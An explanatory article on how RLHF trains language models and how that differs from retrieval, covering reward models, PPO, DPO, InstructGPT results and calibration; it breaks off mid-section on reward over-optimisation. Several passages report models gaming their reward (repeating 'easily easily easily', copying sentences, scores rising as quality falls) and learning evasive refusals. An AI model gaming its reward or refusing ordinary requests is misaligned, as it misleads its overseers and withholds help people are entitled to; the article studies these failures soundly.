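# Reinforcement learning from human feedback, and how it differs from retrieving live information

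## Where a language model's information comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People compare a model's answers, and training then changes the model so that it gives more answers like the ones they preferred. Retrieval is a separate technique in which software finds documents, such as this morning's news reports, and gives them to the model along with the user's question. Many chatbots use both, and a user cannot tell from a good answer alone which technique made it good. Understanding the difference requires knowing what a model does between receiving a question and answering it.

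### From probabilities to an answer

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or part of a word. To produce an answer, the software that runs the model picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

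The usual notation writes x for the text that the model receives and y for an answer. The expression p(y|x) is then the probability of answer y given x. Because the answer comes out token by token, its probability is a product:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer in order.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot who won yesterday's election, but the model's training data ends several months before the vote. The candidates were Rivera and Holm, and Holm won. The model might assign the first token "Rivera" a probability of 0.6 and "Holm" 0.3 (these numbers are invented), with the remaining 0.1 going to other openings, such as the "I" of "I have no information about that". If "won" follows either name with a probability of 0.9, "Rivera won" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and "Holm won" has 0.27. The software usually draws tokens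 at random in proportion to their probabilities, so two people who ask the same question on the same day may get different answers.

### Weights, and how training sets them

A language model's weights determine which probabilities it produces for a given text. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, and their values are largely set during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Pretraining starts with more or less random weights and a huge collection of text. The procedure feeds the model a passage, looks up the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It then repeats this with other passages. Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, an essay on his software weblog, describes months of computation over several terabytes of text (Wikipedia, much of the web, books, newspapers, academic papers),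 at a cost of potentially millions of dollars in electricity.

A model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because many passages in its training text shifted the weights towards that continuation. Nobody typed the fact in, and it has no entry of its own as it would in a database. Riemer and Peter (2025), in *AI doesn't really 'learn'*, an article for general readers, therefore call such systems "language models, not knowledge models". They grant that a surprising amount of knowledge ends up in the weights anyway, but argue that one can't rely on it as one would on a reference work.

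A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it might well respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions occur in its data. Post-training, which means all the training after pretraining, turns the model into an assistant that people can use. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and RLHF. The newest systems are still trained in this order. For example, Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as the product of pretraining on large datasets and then "substantial post-training".

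When training ends, the developer has a very large file of numbers, called weights. Willison quotes Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, as saying that tens of thousands of identical servers then load this file, which never changes after that. The model uses the weights to answer questions without changing them. Riemer and Peter distinguish systems that learn at run time, such as Netflix's recommendation algorithm, from ChatGPT, which learns only at training time. They write that changing what ChatGPT has learned takes costly retraining, or fine-tuning for smaller adjustments.

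### Context, and why a chatbot seems to remember

When the weights are fixed, new information can reach the model only through the input text x, called the context. In a chat product, the context normally holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), then the conversation so far, and then any documents the user or the software has supplied.

The context explains an experience that misleads many users. Someone mentions in her first message that her name is Ana, and twenty minutes later the chatbot still addresses her correctly. It looks as if the model had learned her name. What happened is that the software sent the whole conversation to the model again with every new message, so that "my name is Ana" was part of x each time. Willison compares the model to a stateless function, a programmer's term for a calculation whose result depends only on its input and which keeps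 nothing from one use to the next. When Ana opens a new chat, x no longer contains her name, and the model has no other place to get it from. (Some products save notes about a user and add them to later contexts, which again leaves the weights alone.)

Willison has heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT to "train" a better bot, and he calls it a waste of time. The information influenced the answers while it was in the context, which is presumably why the method seemed to work.

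The context also has a maximum length. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a limit of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, one of the strongest of autumn 2026. That is nearly 800,000 words by Willison's rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of a word, and more than most conversations need. If a conversation exceeds the limit, the earliest details drop out, and the chatbot appears to forget them.

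A conversation can change a language model's weights only through a later round of training, so it doesn't change the weights of the model the user is talking to at the time. Willison points out that many providers' terms allow them to use conversations to improve their models, but he finds it hard to establish what they do with those conversations. Anthropic says that the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include data from users' feedback or bug reports, or data that users have explicitly permitted it to use.

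### The knowledge cutoff

Because pretraining data has to be assembled beforehand, every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all four models in its November 2026 line-up: Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI gives April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives March 2026 for that model.

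A model is therefore out of date on the day it comes out. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, about four months after its cutoff, and the gap grows for as long as people use the model.

A single cutoff date also makes the limit of a model's knowledge look sharper than it is. Google DeepMind warns that Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge of some domains may stop at January 2025, fourteen months before the official cutoff. Anthropic publishes two dates, one for the end of the training data and one for the end of reliable knowledge. The two coincide in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the specification of a model from September 2026. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, that specification gives a knowledge cutoff five months before the end of the training data reported in Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* A likely reason for such gaps is that people keep writing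 about an event for years, so a collection that stops in June will hold plenty about the previous summer but only the first reports about May.

### Why a model may name a winner anyway

A language model still produces text when asked about an event after its cutoff, whereas a database returns nothing for a missing record. In the procedure described above, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens for any input, and the software picks one without checking the result against the world.

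In the election example, the training data contains months of polls, forecasts and campaign reports. It also contains thousands of reports on earlier elections, nearly all of which state the winner as fact. Both make an answer such as "Rivera won" more likely, especially if Rivera was ahead in the spring. A model has no clock, so it cannot infer from the word "yesterday" that the vote took place after its training data ends unless the context includes today's date.

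The same process explains the confident tone. The output contains the chosen token but not its probability, so the user reads the same sentence whether "Rivera" had a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. A model can write "probably", but only if hedged wording was itself a likely continuation.

"Rivera won" is a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. It is also a hallucination if the model names the defeated incumbent as the winner because the incumbent held the office throughout its training data. If the model happens to sample "Holm won", the statement is true and so not a hallucination, but the user has no more reason to trust it, because the same process produced it from the same outdated text.

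A wrong answer still isn't inevitable, because "I have no information about that" is also a sequence of tokens, and post-training can make it more probable. Anthropic's help page says only that a model "may not have accurate information" about events after its cutoff. One has to measure how often a model guesses, and Anthropic's results show that this depends only partly on how much the model knows. Anthropic asked its models factual questions on 41 subjects, without letting them look anything up, and marked each answer as right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5, and also slightly more wrong ones. It knew more, but still answered some questions it would have done better to decline. The test covers factual questions in general, not recent events in particular, so it doesn't show how often models guess on questions like the one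 about the election.

### Two ways to change an answer

In p(y|x), the weights determine the function p, and x is the context. Getting a different p(y|x) for the same question requires changing the weights or the context.

Anthropic's evaluation of political even-handedness in the same two Sonnet models shows both kinds of change. The test uses 1,350 paired requests on 150 political topics. The requests in each pair differ only in their political standpoint. For example, a request about healthcare policy is written once as a Democrat might phrase it and once as a Republican might. Another Claude model judged whether the two answers were similar in depth and quality, and whether they acknowledged other points of view. Anthropic tested each model once with no added instructions and once on claude.ai, where a system prompt precedes the request.

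| Model | Measure | No added instructions | With the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Even-handedness | 86.2% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Acknowledging other views | 45.7% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Even-handedness | 97.9% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Acknowledging other views | 41.4% | 60.2% |

Within a row, the weights stay the same and only the context differs. Adding text to Sonnet 5's context raised its even-handedness score by 9.5 points. Sonnet 5.5 scored higher still without any added text, because Anthropic's training had given it different weights.

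On acknowledging other views, Sonnet 5.5 scored slightly lower than the older Sonnet 5 without a system prompt, but clearly higher with one. The system prompt raised Sonnet 5.5's score by 18.8 points and Sonnet 5's by only 7.2. These results call for some caution because the company graded its own models with another of its models, and the wording of the system prompt may have differed between the two. Still, we would expect this pattern if training also affects how strongly a model responds to the information in its context.

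For the election question, the two routes differ mostly in speed and reach. A developer could add reports of Holm's victory to the training data, and in some months the next model would have a good chance of naming Holm to everyone who asks. Or somebody could put one of those reports into the context today. With the report in x, the probability of "Holm won" might rise from 0.27 to 0.95 immediately, but only for that conversation. The user can paste in an article, or software can add one. OpenAI recommends its web search tool to developers to bridge the gap between a model's cutoff and current events.

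RLHF changes the model's weights, which affects how it responds to every later question, from any user, until the developer trains it again. Retrieval does not alter the weights. It changes the text in the context that the model uses to produce its next answer.

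## How RLHF turns human judgements into changed weights

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something and receives a number for the result, and the training procedure adjusts the program to earn higher numbers. In a video game, the score can serve as this number, but a tactful letter of complaint has no score. People could grade each attempt by hand, but training may take millions of attempts. RLHF needs far fewer human judgements because developers train a second model on those judgements and use it to grade the attempts.

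Strictly defined, RLHF is reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from a model fitted to human judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual sequence. Developers start with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then train a reward model on people's comparisons, and finally run reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores.

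Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy", a term for any rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here an action is an answer, so the policy is the function p(y|x), which papers usually write as π(y|x).

### Starting from example answers

For supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on this small collection the same way it trained on general text in pretraining.

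A model can learn a lot this way, but imitation training penalizes serious and trivial departures from the example alike. Suppose an example summary of a news story includes the phrase "a big fire". A model that puts its probability on "large" instead of "big" gets about the same loss as one that puts it on "small", although only "small" gets the story wrong. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) give this as one reason to look beyond imitation. Another is that the model learns to imitate poor examples along with good ones.

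Good example answers are also expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is rarely a single correct answer. Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

RLHF doesn't require the example answers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained some of their summarisation models directly from a pretrained model, without showing them any human-written summaries. Most later systems train on example answers first because this gives reinforcement learning a better starting point.

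### Comparing answers

Next, the developer collects prompts and samples several answers to each from the model. A rater reads two answers and picks the better one. Ziegler and colleagues had raters choose the best of four, to get more information from each reading of the prompt. The answers needn't all come from one model. Stiennon and colleagues mixed summaries from the current policy with summaries from its starting version and from the people who wrote the original posts.

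Liu and colleagues take a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. A user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 answered that Cyril Ramaphosa was president as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

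A preference comparison consists of the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, without the reason for that choice. This user may have cared about the correct name, the advice to check, or the full sentence, and the comparison would be the same in each case.

Grades from 1 to 10 proved inconsistent when Ziegler and colleagues tried them in an earlier version of their work, although a grade would seem to yield more information than a comparison. Two careful raters often used the scale differently, and raters shifted their standards as the model's answers changed. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had also found, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), that people compare more consistently than they grade.

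Comparisons are still noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts, any two of them agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Their hired raters agreed with them less than half the time. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained their raters closely and asked them to compare only two summaries, reported 77% agreement between raters and researchers. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so 77% is about as high as one could expect.

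### The reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which produces the token probabilities, with a new layer that produces one number. The new layer starts with random weights, so its scores are meaningless at first.

To train the scores on comparisons, one needs a rule that connects two rewards with a choice between two answers. RLHF normally uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

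P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of answers A and B, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. The further r_A rises above r_B, the closer the probability comes to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates who will win.

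The loss is a measure of how badly the prediction fitted the rater's choice:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

The reward model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the rater's choice. The loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows large as it approaches 0.

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives GPT-4's answer about South Africa a reward of 1.2 and "Jacob Zuma" a reward of 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% probability that a rater will prefer GPT-4's answer. The user did prefer it, so the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31.

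If the user had picked "Jacob Zuma" instead, the difference would be 0.2 − 1.2 = −1.0. The reward model gives that choice a probability of 27%, so the loss would be about 1.31.

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to lower the average loss over all comparisons. The more surprising a comparison is, the harder it pulls on the two rewards. In the first case the pull is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, which widens the gap between the rewards. In the second case it is 0.73, which narrows the gap. If 100 users judged the same pair and 73 of them preferred GPT-4's answer, the pulls in the two directions would cancel out and the gap would stay at 1.0. The gap therefore reflects how reliably people prefer one answer to the other, so a small improvement that everybody notices can produce a larger gap than an important one that half the raters miss.

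The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change any prediction. Developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted the rewards so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that all raters share one scale of quality and differ only by chance. Liu and colleagues consider this a serious simplification, because raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and a reward model that ignores these differences may represent the intended users badly. Some researchers multiply the difference in rewards by a reliability factor for each rater. A factor of 2 raises the 73% in the example to 88%, while a factor of 0 lowers it to 50%, which describes a rater who picks at random. Christiano and colleagues used a cruder correction, assuming that raters chose at random one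 time in ten.

### Reinforcement learning against the score

Developers now have a model that can score any answer in a moment, and they use it to train the policy. In standard RLHF, training looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_start)

The expected reward is the average score of the policy's answers over a large set of prompts. The second term is the KL penalty, named after Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The starting model, π_start, is usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

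For a single answer, the reward after the penalty is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π_start(y|x))

and the KL divergence is the average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers. Suppose the starting model gave an answer a probability of one in a thousand and the policy now gives it four in a thousand. The ratio is 4 and its logarithm 1.39. With β at 0.1, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the penalty is 0.14, which takes a reward of 1.2 down to 1.06. Now take a string of nonsense that the starting model would produce once in 10²⁰ attempts and the policy produces half the time. Its penalty is about 4.5. Unless the reward model scores the nonsense far above every sensible answer, the policy gains nothing from it.

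According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from settling on one stock answer. It also keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, since its scores for very different text may be meaningless. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty, using a classifier for positive product reviews as the reward. The policy soon wrote strings like "easily easily easily", which the classifier presumably scored highly as enthusiasm.

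A programming error in the same project helps show what each term contributes. In a run meant to produce cheerful text, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The policy still wrote fluent English, but it was now optimized for the lowest possible ratings. Raters had been told to mark down sexually explicit text, so the model produced it in response to every prompt.

### The policy-gradient step and PPO

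The objective defines a good policy but gives no procedure for finding one. Developers mostly use policy-gradient methods, which Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe as standard practice in a growing number of fields. One step runs as follows:

1. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the software subtracts the KL penalty.
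3. The software compares each result with the reward it expected for that prompt. The difference is the advantage.
4. It adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the formula for updating the weights. They move in the direction of the average of ∇log π(y|x) × A, where A is the advantage and ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in which changing the weights raises the log-probability of answer y to prompt x fastest.

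If the expected reward for the question about South Africa is 0.7, an answer that scores 1.2 has an advantage of +0.5, and "Jacob Zuma", which scores 0.2, has an advantage of −0.5 (leaving the penalty aside). The step makes the first answer more probable and the second less probable. The policy has to generate an answer before the step can reinforce it, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it is shown a better answer to copy.

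The expected reward comes from another model, the value function, which learns during training to predict how well the policy will do. Stiennon and colleagues made the value function the same size as the policy and started it as a copy of the reward model. Their set-up involved four large networks: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value function. This is one reason RLHF has a reputation for needing a lot of computing resources.

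A batch of sampled answers gives only a rough idea of the right direction, and a large step in a slightly wrong direction can spoil the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm in all the early language-model work, therefore limits how much one update can gain by changing a probability. In RLHF it works on single tokens. For each token, PPO computes the ratio ρ of its new probability to its probability before the update, and maximises the average of

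min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of the range. Let ε be 0.2, and suppose a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.30. Raising it to 0.36 improves the objective. Raising it further brings no additional gain, so the update has no reason to continue. For a token with a negative advantage, the gain stops at 0.24. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, taking the minimum makes the objective a pessimistic estimate: it ignores gains from a large change but still counts the harm. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as a cheap approximation to older methods, which enforced a similar limit with more computation.

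Clipping restrains how far each update moves the policy from where it was just before, but a thousand small updates could still move it far from the starting model. The KL penalty restrains this cumulative drift by penalizing the policy's distance from the starting model throughout training.

No person takes part in this process. Ziegler and colleagues point out that the human data serves only to train the reward model. They used at most 60,000 human labels in a run but had the policy produce two million answers, more than 30 for each label. To train OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) collected human comparisons for 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

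As the policy changes, its answers become less like those the raters saw. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new answers, retrain the reward model and run reinforcement learning again. When Christiano and colleagues trained a program to play the video game Pong using only comparisons of clips from the start of training, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on without end.

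When the last round is over, the developer keeps the policy's new weights. An ordinary chat needs neither the raters nor the reward model.

### From simulated robots to summaries

Researchers had been training programs on human ratings and rankings for years, mostly on small problems. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that the approach could work with large neural networks. Their raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the one that looked better.

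On eight simulated robotics tasks, programs trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched programs that received the task's true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. Programs trained on 5,500 comparisons improved on most of them, but the program trained with human raters never got past the first level of Q*bert. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score, apparently because raters gave credit for any progress towards passing another car.

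The researchers also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task whose reward is hard to write down. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The rater only had to recognise the better backflip, just as someone rating a language model only has to recognise the better answer.

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language in 2019, using a 774-million-weight version of GPT-2. They trained it with only 5,000 comparisons to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Raters preferred its cheerful continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases, and its descriptive ones in 86%.

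Summarisation went less well, despite excellent ratings. After 60,000 comparisons, raters preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 96% of the time. But the model was mostly copying, lifting whole sentences from the source in 71% of cases for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and the instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The researchers suspected that some raters also checked for copied sentences because that was quicker than checking the facts. The reward model learned from the raters' actual judgements, which didn't quite match what the researchers wanted.

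Stiennon and colleagues took more care with the raters the following year. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement, and they collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries of their RLHF model with 1.3 billion weights to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger, with only supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 43%. Some of the RLHF models' advantage came from writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, the figure for the larger RLHF model, with 6.7 billion weights, was still about 65%.

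These results explain much of the interest in RLHF, because a modest number of human judgements improved summaries more than a tenfold increase in model size did. Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from summaries to many kinds of instructions, which is close to how today's chatbots use it.

### What counts as RLHF

Several other training methods resemble RLHF or commonly accompany it, and writers don't always keep them apart.

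| Method | Source of the training signal | Separate reward model | Reinforcement learning | RLHF in the strict sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | People write example answers | No | No | No |
| RLHF | People compare answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direct preference optimisation | People compare answers | No | No | No, but often included |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | A language model compares answers | Usually | Usually | No |
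| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | A program checks answers | No | Yes | No |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the closest relative. It rests on a mathematical result about the objective with the KL penalty: for the policy that best satisfies it, one can read off the difference in reward between two answers from the policy's own probabilities. The separate reward model then becomes unnecessary. DPO puts those probabilities straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and minimises

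loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y_w|x) / π_start(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_start(y_l|x))])

where y_w is the answer that the rater preferred and y_l the other one. At the start the policy equals the starting model, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.63 with β at 0.1. The policy generates no answers during this training, so DPO works much like supervised fine-tuning on pairs.

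Liu and colleagues find that DPO is much simpler to run than PPO, but not better in every situation. A separate reward model can work better when comparisons are scarce or the assumptions behind DPO's formula fit badly.

DPO uses human feedback and has the same objective as RLHF, but it involves no reinforcement learning, so whether it counts as RLHF depends on how literally one takes the name. Liu and colleagues discuss it in a survey titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but contrast it with "standard two-stage RLHF". People who say a company "uses RLHF" may well mean DPO. For most purposes this loose usage does little harm, because human comparisons determine the new weights in both cases.

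In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model takes the rater's place. The best-known version is constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. It begins with a written list of principles, called the constitution. In the first stage, a model answers prompts, criticises its answers against the principles and rewrites them. The developer then uses the rewritten answers for supervised fine-tuning. In the second stage, the model produces pairs of answers and an AI evaluator picks the better one in each pair. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, or to train the policy directly.

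The second stage can use exactly the same methods as RLHF. People still influence the result by choosing the principles, but they don't judge the answers, so the strict definition excludes this approach. A reward model that learns from both human and AI comparisons is a borderline case, and probably a common one.

Checkable rewards suit tasks where software can check the answer. A program compares the solution to a maths problem with the known result, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, is a prominent example. This is reinforcement learning in the full sense, and the update can work much as in RLHF, but it uses no human preferences or learned score. A policy that never solves a hard problem gets a 0 every time and learns nothing from it, whereas a human comparison, though it may be unreliable, always favours one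 answer over the other.

A reward model can also affect answers without changing the language model's weights. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes several answers to the user's question, the reward model scores them, and the software shows the user the highest-scoring one. Human judgements influence what the user sees, but because the weights don't change, this isn't RLHF in the strict sense. It does use a component that developers usually build for RLHF.

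### The part that human comparisons play today

Both AI feedback and checkable rewards reduce the need for human raters. According to Liu and colleagues, studies suggest that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarising and dialogue, at a much lower cost. Checkable rewards have become important for mathematics and programming.

Liu and colleagues describe checkable rewards as a complement to RLHF rather than a replacement, because a program can establish that code passes its tests but not that an explanation is helpful or that a reply has the right tone. An AI judge can supply preferences for such tasks, but it may be biased or overconfident, and training will then pass its faults on to the policy. They write that many systems therefore keep some human supervision as a reference point. Researchers are also working on ways to correct a large number of cheap AI comparisons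 with a small number of careful human ones. Human evaluation remains the standard against which developers check automatic judges when assessing whether a finished model has improved.

The argument about subjective tasks seems sound, but we can't infer from it how much human data goes into a current model. Liu and colleagues, who work at universities and draw on published research, give no figures for the share of human comparisons in any commercial chatbot's post-training. Anthropic states that the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include users' feedback, but a company can use feedback for purposes other than training a reward model. It is therefore safer to say that a 2026 chatbot has gone through post-training, in which human preferences probably played some part, than to attribute its manner to RLHF alone.

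## What RLHF does to a model's behaviour

Isolating the effect of RLHF requires comparing a model before and after it while keeping everything else the same. The most detailed public comparison for a general assistant is probably still the one for InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022 from its language model GPT-3, shortly before ChatGPT.

### What each stage added to InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to supply the human data. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts with example answers. For the reward model, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

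Raters then judged answers to prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, although both have 175 billion weights. When the researchers added a carefully chosen introduction with examples to GPT-3's context, the figure fell to 71%, so text in the context could produce part of the improvement that came from training. Raters even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion weights, to the full-size GPT-3.

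These figures combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time against a model of the same size that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, and this figure measures the effect of the reinforcement learning step.

On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising, GPT-3 made something up in 41% of answers and InstructGPT in 21%. The improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, since GPT-3 with that step alone invented content less often than InstructGPT did. The reinforcement learning step made this fault worse, even though raters preferred InstructGPT's answers overall.

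Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) and translation from French. The researchers call such losses an "alignment tax". To reduce the losses, they mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage and rewarded the policy for predicting it well. This raised scores on every test and lifted HellaSwag above GPT-3's level, but DROP, SQuAD and translation remained below it. A stronger KL penalty worked less well, since it substantially reduced reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

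The raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had supplied none, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. The model had therefore learned more than the quirks of its own raters. However, both groups came from the same agencies, and the training raters were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia who worked from OpenAI's instructions.

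### Refusals and tone

Those instructions strongly influenced InstructGPT's behaviour. During training, OpenAI prioritised helpfulness even when a request was potentially harmful, and the finished model mostly did what users asked. When asked to be respectful, it wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced far more than GPT-3.

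Raters can instead train a model to refuse by preferring refusals to harmful answers, and Ouyang and colleagues planned to try this next. The model then has to learn from the comparisons how to refuse as well as when. In one comparison from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, a user asks how to get a dog high. One answer is an objection that a dog should experience the world sober, and the other is a claim not to understand the question. The rater preferred the second. Neither answer helps the user, but a reward model trained on many such choices would score evasive refusals above refusals that give a reason.

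InstructGPT's tone also shows that an instruction to raters can have a stronger effect than intended. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict this, and went on to discuss the cannonball's size, weight and density. OpenAI had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about uncertainty. The researchers suspect that raters therefore favoured hedged answers, and that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general.

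### Variety and calibration

RLHF can make a model's answers more uniform even if nobody dislikes the alternatives. The reason lies in the objective with the KL penalty. For the policy that best satisfies it, any two answers A and B to the same prompt obey

π(A|x) / π(B|x) = π_start(A|x) / π_start(B|x) × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to open a birthday poem in either of two ways, and 55% of raters prefer the first. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the rewards then differ by 0.2. With β at 0.1, the ratio of the probabilities grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so the trained model uses the first opening 88% of the time. With β at 0.05, that share rises to 98%. β would have to be 1 for the model to reproduce the raters' 55–45 split. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but it still pushes the model towards the opening that most raters prefer.

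Still, RLHF may not be the cause when a model gives repetitive answers. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on an AI forum, corrects a well-known case. Its author, like many others, had spent months attributing the odd behaviour of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to RLHF, then learned that OpenAI had probably not used RLHF on that model.

The same sharpening can affect calibration. When a well-calibrated model assigns answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are correct. Pretraining encourages this because it trains the model to match how often each continuation occurs, whereas a reward model's score doesn't require that match.

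In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five families of open models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, at the available stages of training. They recorded the probability each version gave to every option, and measured firmness as the log-probability of the top option minus that of the runner-up. Post-training multiplied this typical gap by 2 to 20. The released models gave their chosen option a median probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above the share of questions they got right. Accuracy rose by only a few points on three of the four tests, but by up to 17 on the fourth.

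This fits earlier reports that post-training damages calibration, although Yao and colleagues stress that they measured firmness, not calibration. Human comparisons cannot explain the whole effect, because in the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 families, supervised fine-tuning made the models firmer before direct preference optimisation (DPO) increased the effect. A phrase such as "I'm fairly sure" in a model's answer may not correspond to any of these probabilities.

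### When the score rises and quality falls

RLHF optimises the reward model's score, which is only an estimate of what people would prefer. At first, answers improve as the score rises. With further training, the policy increasingly produces answers whose scores overstate their quality, and the score keeps rising while real quality falls. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

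Tracking the effect with human raters would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model, with 6 billion weights, labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and scored its answers with the gold model.

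The gold score rose, peaked and fell as the smaller model's score went on climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data, the gold score follows

- for best-of-N sampling: d × (a − b × d)
- for reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

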